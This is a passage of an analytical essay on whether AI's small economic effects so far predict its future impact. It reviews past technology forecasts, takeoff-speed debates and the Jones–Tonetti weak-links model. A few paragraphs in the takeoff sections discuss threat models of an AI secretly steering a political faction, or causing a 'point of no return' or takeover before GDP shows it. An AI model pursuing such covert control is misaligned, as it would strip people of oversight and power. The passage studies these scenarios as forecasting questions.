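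Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, applied the lesson to AI in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he compared talk of an AI bubble with the early weeks of Covid-19, when commentators dismissed the pandemic even though the trend in cases already made it obvious. He cited several sets of tests on which AI models had been improving exponentially. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* calls the tendency to underestimate AI progress "exponential blindness".

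Schrittwieser was right that AI would keep improving quickly. But his data measure what AI models can do, while forecasts based on the small effects so far are about what the economy gains from those models. The share of working hours that involve AI grew by only about a tenth in the year to mid-2026. Anyone who expects economic effects to grow as fast as test scores needs a separate argument that businesses will turn new abilities into output at the same pace.

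Many exponential trends also stop early. Each wave of Covid-19 infections, for example, grew exponentially for a while and then peaked. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that the process would continue "uninhibited", so allowing for a slowdown was a mistake. People outside the laboratory have no such assurance, and someone who has seen many fads come and go may be sensible to expect growth to fade.

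The two technologies in the table show how far off two simple ways of extrapolating can be. Suppose one forecaster assumes that adoption will keep rising by the same number of points as in the first year, and another assumes that it will keep multiplying by the same factor. For the technology with the 10 percent ceiling, they predict 6 and 31 percent after five years. Adoption reaches 8.6 percent, so the first forecaster is much closer. For the technology with the 80 percent ceiling, they predict 7 and 51 percent. Adoption reaches 32.7 percent, so the second forecaster is closer. Correcting people's intuitions about exponential growth would turn the first kind of forecaster into the second, which helps only if the ceiling is high.

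## How often do technologies with little early impact turn out to matter?

Early adoption figures are a poor guide to how widely a technology will eventually be used, so a forecaster can look at what became of other technologies that seemed minor at a similar stage. People who argue about AI often do this, but they usually rely on a few famous mistakes. Optimists cite the experts who dismissed the internet, and sceptics cite mistaken forecasts about nuclear electricity. These cases are more useful once we know what people said, what evidence they had, and whether the evidence or their reasoning was at fault.

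### The internet and solar power

In February 1995, Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been using computer networks for two decades, called the internet a "trendy and oversold community" in Newsweek. He wrote in the opening, quoted in Wondermark's *True Stuff*, that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper" and that no computer network would change how government works.

In his column, which The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* reprints, Stoll made much the same inference that people now make about AI. If online shopping was about to make stores obsolete, he asked, why did his local mall do more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month? He added that the internet lacked salespeople and a trustworthy way to send money, in a passage included in Elon University's record of early predictions.

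Stoll described the online shopping of 1995 fairly, but he wrongly treated its defects as permanent. Companies could fix the payment problem and had good reason to. His evidence was also going out of date. WJC (2018) points out in *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* that Stoll's 1995 book, *Silicon Snake Oil*, said little about the World Wide Web, which graphical browsers and better search engines were just then making popular. Stoll was mostly judging the older, text-based internet, much as someone today might judge language models by the image classifiers of 2018.

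Stoll's column was partly right. He called the internet a "wasteland of unfiltered data", and he was right that no CD-ROM would replace a competent teacher. He was more measured in an interview with the Canadian magazine Maclean's, where he said that the internet wasn't worthless and that within ten years somebody would work out how to charge for information on it. Wondermark's verdict that his book was "wrong about basically everything" is too harsh.

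The economist Paul Krugman made the other famous error about the internet when he predicted, in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (Krugman, 1998), that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". Snopes traces the quotation to the June 1998 issue of the technology magazine Red Herring, where it appeared in a list of short predictions printed with the article, with no estimate to support it. The economist Robin Hanson had winced at the line but thought Krugman was "allowing himself a little hyperbole" (Hanson, 2000, in an email exchange).

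Krugman's reasoning about the internet was poor. The number of possible connections in a network grows with the square of the number of users, and enthusiasts took that number as a measure of the network's value. Krugman objected that "most people have nothing to say to each other". He was right that most possible connections are worthless, but a network can be valuable even if people use only a tiny fraction of them, and people also went online to shop and look things up.

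In the same list, Krugman predicted that productivity growth would drop sharply in 1998, because he thought the good figures for 1997 were a blip and underlying growth was probably 1.5 percent or less. He later said of the productivity boom, "I was wrong, OK?" (Econlib, 2014). The evidence was more to blame for this error, since official statistics had barely begun to show the 1990s revival and government forecasters held similar views.

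The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, had much better data about solar power and still underestimated its growth for years. Its *World Energy Outlook* for 2010 projected that the world would have about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world reached that level around the start of 2015, and by the end of 2024 it had more than ten times as much. Successive editions projected that yearly installations would stay roughly level, but they kept rising.

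The agency presents these projections as showing what would happen if governments kept to their stated policies, not as forecasts. A change of policy could excuse one miss, but it's a poor excuse for a long run of misses in the same direction. The price of solar panels had been falling by about 20 percent with every doubling of total production, so each year's installations made the next year's cheaper. The agency could see prices falling, but it underestimated how much this would increase future demand.

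### Nuclear electricity, driverless cars and radiology

In September 1954, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that it was "not too much to expect" that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". He was listing hopes for the next generation, including an end to famines, and gave no cost estimate. The United States had no commercial nuclear power station at the time.

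Strauss had good evidence that a little uranium releases an enormous amount of energy. But fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. Most of it comes from building the plant, and in the United States construction became more expensive over time. The promise about price failed, but nuclear power still went on to supply about a tenth of the world's electricity, so it is a bad example of a technology that never mattered.

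Fusion and nanotechnology are better examples of that. The 2019 essay *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the US government had spent more than $30 billion on fusion research, but no one had generated electricity from fusion. Governments had also put more than $20 billion into nanotechnology, partly because the National Science Foundation forecast in 2001 that the market would be worth $1 trillion by 2015. By 2019 the market for the most celebrated nanomaterials, graphene and carbon nanotubes, was well under $5 billion and hardly growing. Early research had shown that such materials had remarkable properties, but had provided very little evidence of how many customers would pay for them.

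Forecasts about driverless cars were more specific. In September 2016 John Zimmer, co-founder of the taxi-app company Lyft, wrote that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. In 2018 the BBC published an article headlined "Why you have (probably) already bought your last car".

By then, test cars could handle most ordinary driving with a person ready to take over. Zimmer inferred that they would soon handle all of it without that person. Each of the remaining situations, such as roadworks or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, was rare, but learning to handle them took many more years of work. In 2021 Lyft still relied on human drivers. By 2026 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was providing hundreds of thousands of paid driverless trips a week in several American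 cities, though these were still a very small share of American car journeys.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said at a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought software would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. In 2025 American hospitals were short of radiologists, and training programmes offered a record number of places. That year Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images.

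Hinton was right that neural networks had become much better at recognising images, but he wrongly inferred from this one task what would happen to a whole job. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scans to do and carry out procedures, and hospitals need someone to take responsibility for a diagnosis. When scans become quicker to read, doctors may also order more of them. If radiologists spend half their time reading scans and software halves that time, a hospital needs a quarter fewer radiologists for the same number of scans. A one-third rise in the number of scans would cancel that saving.

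### Verdicts that changed

Several of these technologies would have been in the opposite group at a different date. In 2021, driverless cars looked clearly oversold. Speech recognition did too for most of the period after 1995. People thought in 1995 that it was almost ready, but it took decades longer to mature, as the venture capitalist Michael Mullany recalled in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016).

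The 2019 essay itself shows the danger of judging too soon. It listed solar power, electric cars and AI as overhyped, alongside fusion and nanotechnology. As evidence against electric cars, it correctly cited Tesla's years of losses, the price of its Model 3, which was about three times that of the cheapest conventional car in America, and the low sales of electric cars. But it also mentioned that batteries were rapidly getting cheaper, which turned out to matter more. By 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrids.

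By contrast, Krugman's prediction has come to look better with time. In May 2000 the philosopher Nick Bostrom found it extraordinary, because Cisco, a maker of network equipment, was probably worth more on the stock market than the whole fax industry. Cisco's shares then lost most of their value within two years, and American productivity growth slowed again from the middle of the decade, close to the date Krugman had named. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* therefore partly defends his claim about economic impact, though not his remark about people having nothing to say. The comparison with fax machines is still hard to accept, given how much people now buy online, but the prediction that the internet would not permanently speed up productivity growth looks far better than it did in 2000.

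Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by judging the date separately from the outcome. Zimmer's five-year forecast failed in 2021 regardless of what Waymo does later, but that failure was weak evidence that driverless taxis would never work. Separating the two can also become an excuse, because a supporter of fusion who never names a date can never be proved wrong. A forecast of late success should therefore include signs of progress to expect in the meantime, such as falling costs or a first paying customer.

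### Why famous errors prove little

Even if the quotations in these cases were all accurate, they wouldn't show how often technologies with little early impact turn out to matter. Suppose 1,000 inventions have little early impact and 100 of them eventually matter. A critic who dismisses them all is right 900 times and an enthusiast who believes in them all is right only 100 times, but anyone could still find ten embarrassing quotations from either.

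People also remember errors for reasons unrelated to how common they are. Few readers would share a 1995 column that correctly predicted the failure of some forgotten product. Stoll's column was obscure until a blogger found it in 2010, by which time the internet's success had made it funny. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, noticed that people also choose examples selectively when they argue about whether anyone can predict the distant future, with believers listing forecasts that look prescient and skeptics listing spectacular failures.

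A base rate must also include the technologies that were forgotten. To calculate one, somebody has to choose a set of technologies without regard to how they turned out, ideally before knowing, and then count how many came to matter.

### Recovery after disappointment

The closest thing to such a count comes from the hype cycle, a chart that the research company Gartner has published since 1995. In Gartner's account, a breakthrough sets off excitement, which rises to a "peak of inflated expectations" and then falls into a "trough of disillusionment". Technologies that survive the trough improve gradually until they are widely used in practice.

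*Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, an August 2024 article in The Economist, tracked breakthrough technologies over time and found that perhaps a fifth went through the whole hype cycle, from early excitement through disappointment to widespread adoption. It estimated that six in ten of the technologies that fell into the disappointment stage never recovered.

These two figures also put rough limits on how many of the technologies succeeded overall. If a fifth of them recovered from the trough, and these were 40 percent of all that fell into it, then about half fell in. Of the other half, some became widely used without any period of disappointment, which The Economist says is common, and others presumably faded without ever causing much excitement. The share that succeeded could therefore range from 20 percent, if none of the other half succeeded, to 70 percent, if all of them did.

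The recovery rate depends on subjective judgements, because nobody measures disillusionment directly and no fixed level of use marks a technology's recovery. Expectations can also rise, fall and rise again for social reasons unrelated to the state of the technology. The Economist counted widespread adoption as success, which is much easier to achieve than a visible effect on the economy.

In 2016, Mullany went through two decades of Gartner's charts because he couldn't find anyone who had checked them. Few technologies had moved through the stages as the model predicts. According to a summary on the ipSpace blog, *Worth Reading* (2020), he found that many technologies died, others progressed without attracting attention, and major ones went unnoticed even as they became mainstream. Smartphones, for example, first appeared on a chart in 2006, already past the supposed trough.

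Mullany's review was one person's reading of the charts. It doesn't give a rate of recovery, but it does show why a rate calculated from the charts could mislead. Gartner's analysts chose what was attracting attention, so the charts include too many technologies that were fashionable but failed and too few that succeeded with little notice. A technology that has had little impact because few people have noticed it may have quite different prospects from one that has already disappointed its customers.

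### Scoring old forecasts

Other researchers have started from old predictions and checked whether they came true. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) examined a sample of predictions that Americans made in those years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had described in a 1967 book as very likely by 2000.

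Two studies covered more recent forecasts. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, had ten US Army scientists assess predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked forecasts made at least ten years ahead in reports by bodies such as NASA and the United Nations.

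| Study | Technology forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Had come true or was doing so | Under half |
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Judges rated it, on average, at least a good prediction that had materialised | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | A tested system existed, was on sale or was in experimental use anywhere in the world | 76% on average, with partial credit |
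| Mullins | 128, made at least ten years ahead | Happened within 30% of the forecast's time span either side of the date | 37% |

Much of the difference between 37 and 76 percent comes from the definitions. An army needs to know whether a weapon could exist, so Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored how widely it was used and counted a forecast as correct if a single working system existed. Mullins was stricter about dates, but still counted a 1967 forecast for the year 2000 as correct if the event happened between about 1990 and 2010.

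The choice of forecasts also matters. In an earlier study that Mullins worked on, which used the same 30 percent rule, only 14 percent of technology forecasts made eleven or more years ahead succeeded, according to Kott and Perconti. The success rate in the later study was more than twice as high, but nothing suggests that forecasters had improved that much. The later study used different documents, and researchers could check only 435 of the 761 forecasts they had collected on all subjects.

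Kahn and Wiener's book is a rare case where several people have scored forecasts from the same source. Krugman, in his article with the fax-machine prediction, estimated that about a third of the book's "very likely" innovations had occurred by 1998. Albright's panel accepted about 45 percent. Mullins passed 12 of the 32 forecasts from the book that researchers could verify, or 37.5 percent, though these weren't all about technology. So even with hindsight, careful people can differ by ten percentage points or so on the share of forecasts that came true.

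Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than any of these results would justify, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concluded that they were probably hugely overconfident, but noted that the book is ambiguous about how far it was meant as prediction. The panel's best-rated forecasts included business computers and satellite broadcasting, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

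This overconfidence supports the sceptics, but Wise found that predictions of no change did only about as well as predictions of change. Wise also found that people were significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects than at predicting the technology itself. Hinton's mistake fits this pattern, and so does the gap between what AI can now do and its effect on productivity so far. A forecaster who has predicted AI's abilities well therefore deserves only limited trust about its economic effects.

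Muehlhauser, whose employer had commissioned the Mullins study, concluded that such studies teach little. Most old forecasts come without probabilities, many are vague, and there is usually no simple method to compare them with. One forecast from 1964 was for a data storage facility with "wide access" by 1991, which might mean thousands of users or billions. Another, in the Mullins sample, was for a light rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942.

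A more basic problem for the AI question is that these studies start with technologies that somebody had predicted, many of which did not exist yet, whereas AI exists and people are using it. They also leave out important technologies that nobody predicted, an omission that Kott and Perconti call a profound limitation. Krugman could not think of any important development since 1967 that was missing from Kahn's list, which suggests that surprises were rare in that period, but that was his impression and not a count.

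### What late bloomers had in common

In the scored forecasts, predictions about information technology were more accurate than predictions about other technologies. About 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication came true, against less than half in every other field. Albright thought this was because computers and communications equipment were already improving and getting cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with an average score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects, but they thought the reasons were far from obvious.

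Falling costs also distinguish solar power from nuclear power. Factories got better at making solar panels by producing millions of identical ones, while American builders put up relatively few nuclear plants, each a huge project. But the cost that falls has to be the main part of what customers pay for. The 2019 essay contrasts online shopping, which benefited from cheaper internet connections, with ride-hailing apps, which use the same cars, drivers and roads as taxis. Cheaper computing did little to lower the cost of a ride as long as a person had to drive the car.

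The essay also recommends asking whether customers already use a technology, what they think of it and whether its suppliers make money. Graphene did badly on this test and fusion had no customers, while the number of people and businesses online was growing quickly in the 1990s. Suppliers' profits are a less reliable sign, since the essay counted Uber's losses as a warning and Uber has since become profitable. Demand from paying customers can also depend on government support. Subsidies in Germany and elsewhere, for example, paid for much of the early growth in solar power that brought prices down.

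Steady technical improvement is the least useful of these signs, because technologies that look promising but fail often improve steadily too. High-temperature superconductors and quantum computers, according to the essay, had measurable records of progress without having reached the market. Improvement is probably necessary for a late success, since a technology with little impact usually has to get better or cheaper before it has more. But improvement doesn't show that anyone will want the technology at its price.

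All of this comes from cases whose outcomes we already know, which makes it easy to find features that fit. Albright's result is the best protection against that, because Kahn and Wiener made their forecasts decades before anybody scored them. But it comes from a single book and a period when computers did unusually well.

### How AI compares

AI's strongest sign is technical improvement, which is also the weakest evidence of later impact. AI also does well on cost, since the price of using a model with a given level of ability has fallen steeply since 2023, even though computer equipment has become more expensive. But for many uses, the model is only part of the cost. A call centre that pays less for its software but still needs the same number of people to check the answers will find that its total costs hardly change.

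The evidence about paying customers is mixed. AI companies' sales and the number of generative AI users have grown quickly, but many users pay nothing, and AI's share of working hours has lately risen slowly. In June 2024, according to 404 Media, Gartner wrote that generative AI had passed its peak of expectations and in most cases had "yet to deliver its anticipated business value". Gartner's latest AI chart shows more concern about whether applications are reliable and earn back their cost than about what models can do. Meanwhile, companies are adopting AI agents faster.

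That makes AI more like solar power in 2010 or the internet in 1995 than like fusion or graphene. The four-in-ten recovery rate is therefore probably too low for the modest claim that AI will eventually matter as much as other successful technologies. Most technologies that failed in the trough lost their users or never had many, whereas AI kept gaining users after Gartner declared the peak over. The main reason for caution is that customers could keep using AI without getting enough from it to justify what companies are spending to build it.

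Past technologies are a poorer guide to AI in other respects. Most entries on Gartner's charts are fairly narrow products with roughly one job each, whereas AI can disappoint in radiology and still succeed in programming. A general-purpose technology is less likely to fail completely because it has many more possible uses, but the average result may still be modest.

It is also unclear whether AI should count as one technology. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, while a succession of them, each building on the last, keeps overall progress exponential. If so, the image classifiers of 2018 and the agents of 2026 count as separate technologies. A sceptic can reply that AI has a single history of promises going back to the 1950s, with several periods when funding collapsed. Fisher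 and Severini argue that disputes about AI's future depend largely on such readings of history, and technical knowledge of AI doesn't settle which reading is better.

These base rates are almost no help in forecasting transformative AI. They count technologies that came into wide use, and hardly any of those changed the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Smartphones, for example, were among the greatest commercial successes of the past twenty years, but they spread to most American adults during the 2010s, when productivity growth was weak.

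## Must a very large effect be preceded by a moderate one?

The history of ordinary technologies provides little evidence about transformative AI, so a forecaster has to work out what the economy would look like just before such a change. Today's flat figures are stronger evidence against an early date if moderate effects would have to come first. AI researchers debate whether they would in terms of "takeoff speed", which is how quickly AI goes from fairly useful to far more capable than people.

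### Christiano's argument for continuity

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful, so the economy would already be growing very fast when the more powerful one arrived. Christiano thought technologies had nearly always developed this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

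Christiano used the argument to predict that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9 percent a year, and doubling in four takes about 19 percent. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, so if he is right, several unmistakable stages of faster growth still lie ahead.

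Past exceptions to this rule are hard to find. The forecaster Kokotajlo searched for them for AI Impacts, a research project, and considered the three centuries after 1300, when world output doubled after not doubling in the previous 1,200 years. He decided that this didn't quite count, because output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then fallen, so part of the later doubling was a recovery.

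But the rule guarantees less warning than it seems to. Output would also double in four years if it grew 3 percent a year for three years and then 83 percent in the fourth. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how smooth progress could produce a curve nearly that steep. Suppose AI can do any work a person can, its output triples every year, and human output stays at 100.

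| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth from human work would make up the difference, so Christiano's prediction barely holds. But AI adds only 2 percentage points to growth in year 1, and an economist could mistake that for an ordinary good year.

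The same arithmetic shows roughly what today's figures rule out. If AI now adds at most half a point to annual growth and its output is tripling each year, that output is at most about 0.75 percent of what people produce. It would need at least another four and a half years to catch up, so a one-year doubling of the economy couldn't start before about 2031. If AI's output were growing tenfold a year, the doubling could start in under eighteen months, and Christiano's prediction would fail. Flat statistics are therefore strong evidence against a transformation in the next year or so, but how far beyond that they count against one depends on how fast AI's output is growing.

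### Kokotajlo's reply

Growth may also be the wrong thing to watch. *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that the event that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Better AI would speed up growth and could cause a point of no return, each after some delay. The two would happen at about the same time only if similar AI abilities caused both and the delays were about equally long.

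The point of no return might come before AI speeds up the whole economy, partly because of cost. Suppose the first AI clever enough to run a political faction from behind the scenes costs $1 million a day. The faction needs only one copy, but no employer would pay that much to replace a clerk. Speeding up the economy could also take years of designing products and building factories, whereas political or military takeovers can be quicker, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market, or someone might use AI to cause a catastrophe before anyone uses it to make the world much richer.

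Kokotajlo's precedent is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. An observer who waited for that growth would have noticed Europe's dominance more than a century late.

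In the comments under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one reader replied that growth was already high by historical standards in 1700. Kokotajlo said he had chosen 1700 because growth first began to look unusual then, and that the point of no return had already passed. They were partly using different data, since the reader's figures were for population and Kokotajlo's for output.

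The analogy has a bigger weakness, which Kokotajlo partly acknowledged. Europeans conquered with ships and guns, but growth sped up later, because of steam engines and factories. The case shows that one technology can redistribute power before another makes the world rich, but not that a single technology can redistribute power without visibly starting to make the world richer. Colonies, ports and forts had also been spreading for two hundred years, so someone watching those instead of world output would have had plenty of warning of the conquest.

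Kokotajlo also considered the objection that there are many more ways for AI to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return, so some growth should come first. He answered that AI might have to automate 30 percent of human tasks to speed up world growth, and by then it could probably do enough to cause a disaster. That is a fair answer about world growth, but AI would earn a lot of money long before reaching that threshold, and he agreed that the market value of leading AI companies was a much better measure than world output.

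His argument is also about people losing control of AI, whereas transformative AI is by definition a change in the economy. Flat statistics can be good evidence that AI won't transform the economy next year without giving any assurance that people will keep control of it.

### Thresholds of reliability

Christiano assumed that a slightly worse AI would be nearly as useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, called this step invalid in a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He pointed out that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first aeroplane weren't just slightly slower aeroplanes. Chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of our impact on the world. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ended.

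Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution hadn't been selecting for the ability to do science or build power stations, while AI developers try to make every version useful. This is a good reason to expect fewer jumps, but some thresholds come from the nature of the task.

Suppose an AI agent processes an insurance claim in 20 steps, and a mistake in any step spoils the claim. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it completes only 36 percent of claims correctly. At 99 percent per step it completes 82 percent, and at 99.9 percent it completes 98 percent. An insurer that requires 95 percent of claims to be correct would still have people check every claim when the agent reached 99 percent per step, and would stop the checks when it reached 99.9 percent. Most of the saving would then come at once, even though the agent had improved steadily.

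The order of the steps matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the share of steps AI could do is a misleading guide to its effect on an occupation when the steps depend on one another. If AI can do every second step, someone has to take over and check the work each time, whereas AI could do the same number of consecutive steps without interruption.

Thresholds like these can produce jumps in particular jobs, but national output would jump only if many jobs crossed their thresholds at about the same time. That was unlikely with earlier machines, because engineers had to improve each kind separately. It is more plausible with AI, because a new model can be more reliable than its predecessor at thousands of tasks from the day it is released. But employers differ in how many mistakes they will tolerate, which would spread the effect over time.

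### Automated research inside AI companies

AI companies are increasingly using AI to speed up their own research. If AI took over all of that research, AI progress could accelerate enormously while national statistics barely changed, because AI researchers are a tiny part of the workforce. People outside the companies would see the results only when a company released them.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two kinds of feedback. Discoveries in one field make research in other fields more productive, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth keeps accelerating if this feedback outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six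 years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this as long as automation advanced fast enough, but much of the disagreement is about whether it will.

Tom Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gave about a 10 percent chance of less than three months, 25 percent of less than a year and 50 percent of less than three years. He warned that these numbers weren't robust. They also describe what AI could do, and businesses would take longer to put it to use. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a podcast interview with Patel, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that AI would probably beat people at every job within about a year of fully automating AI research.

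So the economy could look ordinary until quite late in the process. But a company would find it hard to keep the whole process to itself, because computing power is expensive. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It can hardly pay for that without selling very capable models.

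A new method of building AI might also come with some warning. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* argues that any such method would first work only on a huge computing cluster, where it could automate large parts of AI research, and that it would be more than a year before someone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. People inside the industry would then have some warning, though it might not show up in GDP figures.

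### Weak links

A weak link is a task that stays slow or costly and so limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. Suppose a bank's staff spend ten hours on each loan application, one step after another, and AI then does nine of those hours' work instantly and for nothing. Every application still needs an hour of someone's time, so the same staff can handle at most ten times as many. If AI takes over only five of the ten hours, they can handle at most twice as many. When AI makes a fraction *f* of the time free, the most that output can rise to is:

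output = 1 / (1 − f) times its old level

Under this formula, most of the gain comes when nearly all of the time has been freed. Freeing the first half only doubles output, but going from 90 to 99 percent raises the limit from ten times the original output to a hundred times. Years of progress could therefore produce little growth, and most of the benefit might not arrive until machines took over the last few human tasks.

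### Jones and Tonetti's model

*Past Automation and Future AI*, by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, applies this idea to the whole American economy. The National Bureau of Economic Research published it in November 2026. A March version, marked "the numbers may change", sets out the model and its results in detail.

In the model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so doing more of one task makes up poorly for doing less of another. Jones and Tonetti measured how much firms had automated by asking ChatGPT's research tool to list essential tasks and estimate when machines had taken them over, a method they call a "heroic measurement". By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

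Machines have also improved at their tasks faster than people have at theirs, by at least 3 percentage points a year. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, the private economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth between then and 2023.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of GDP. With an elasticity of σ, output would rise to:

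(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)) times its old level

They assume that cognitive work that could be done at a computer accounts for a third of GDP. Making all of it free would raise GDP by less than a fifth. That gain seems remarkably small, partly because the calculation excludes displaced workers from all other jobs. If these workers moved into the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, GDP would rise by nearly half under the same production function, even without any new machines.

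To simulate the future, they let automation speed up research too, so better machines lead to new ideas, which lead to more automation. They try two rates of improvement, one matching American private business since 1950 and the other matching the computer industry.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement of machines relative to people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
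| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| When growth could become explosive | Not for at least 75 years | Shortly before 2060 |

In the slower version, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. Growth eventually explodes if machines can do every task and falls to a low rate if people must always do a few. The two paths look the same for 75 years, so today's statistics can't show which one the economy is on.

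In the faster version, growth should already be above 4 percent. It isn't, so the whole economy has not yet started to improve as the computer industry did. It could still do so later, and would then follow the same path some years behind.

The long-run results are fragile. When the human share of tasks keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero, growth explodes if this measure of feedback is above one:

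feedback ≈ (0.5 + 1.43 × x) / 3

Here *x* is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. It is about 1.7 for private business and 4 for computers, and the tipping point is 1.75. A small error in ChatGPT's history of automation could therefore mean that the true figure for private business is above the tipping point, though the difference would take many decades to show.

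The model's projections have also changed between versions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites an earlier result that output would be 4 percent higher by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) cites growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario, compared with just under 10 percent in the late-March version. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, largely because of earlier automation. The model is more useful for showing how weak links work than for predicting when effects will occur.

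### What follows if weak links matter

Weak links can explain why very capable AI has had little effect on the economy so far. But the same explanation implies slow growth for years to come, because removing one weak link usually leaves another. Someone who accepts it and still forecasts a sudden boom needs a reason to think that most of the remaining weak links will disappear at about the same time. Fully automated research or very capable robots might be such a reason.

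Many economists expect the moderate effect to be the main one, at least for a while. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, which would double incomes in about 15 years. For growth to reach double digits, automation would have to be fast in every industry and consumers would have to keep spending on the automated goods rather than on things that still need people, among other conditions. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

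AI could become dangerous before it can automate every weak link. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that damage to a single link can cause great harm, so an AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system. This supports Kokotajlo's claim about the order of events better than the conquest of the Americas does. Jones, who has been on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic since June 2026, still expects large economic gains to require automating nearly all the weak links.

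### AI revenue as a test

GDP could fail to reflect powerful AI for another reason. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* mentions the view that governments will keep AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine, and suggests looking for other measures. An obvious one is the revenue of AI companies, which shows what customers will pay for AI before its benefits have spread through the economy. This revenue should become very large if Christiano is right.

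According to Greenblatt, Christiano seems to have expected AI to earn more than $10 trillion a year before any AI could easily take over the world, and has probably lowered that figure since. Greenblatt thinks $10 trillion is unlikely but plausible, and that AI will probably pass $1 trillion a year before that point. When he wrote, AI companies' revenue was roughly $130 billion a year, about 0.4 percent of US GDP, and had been tripling annually. Yudkowsky's view implied much less revenue, so Greenblatt judged that events were closer to Christiano's view on a logarithmic scale.

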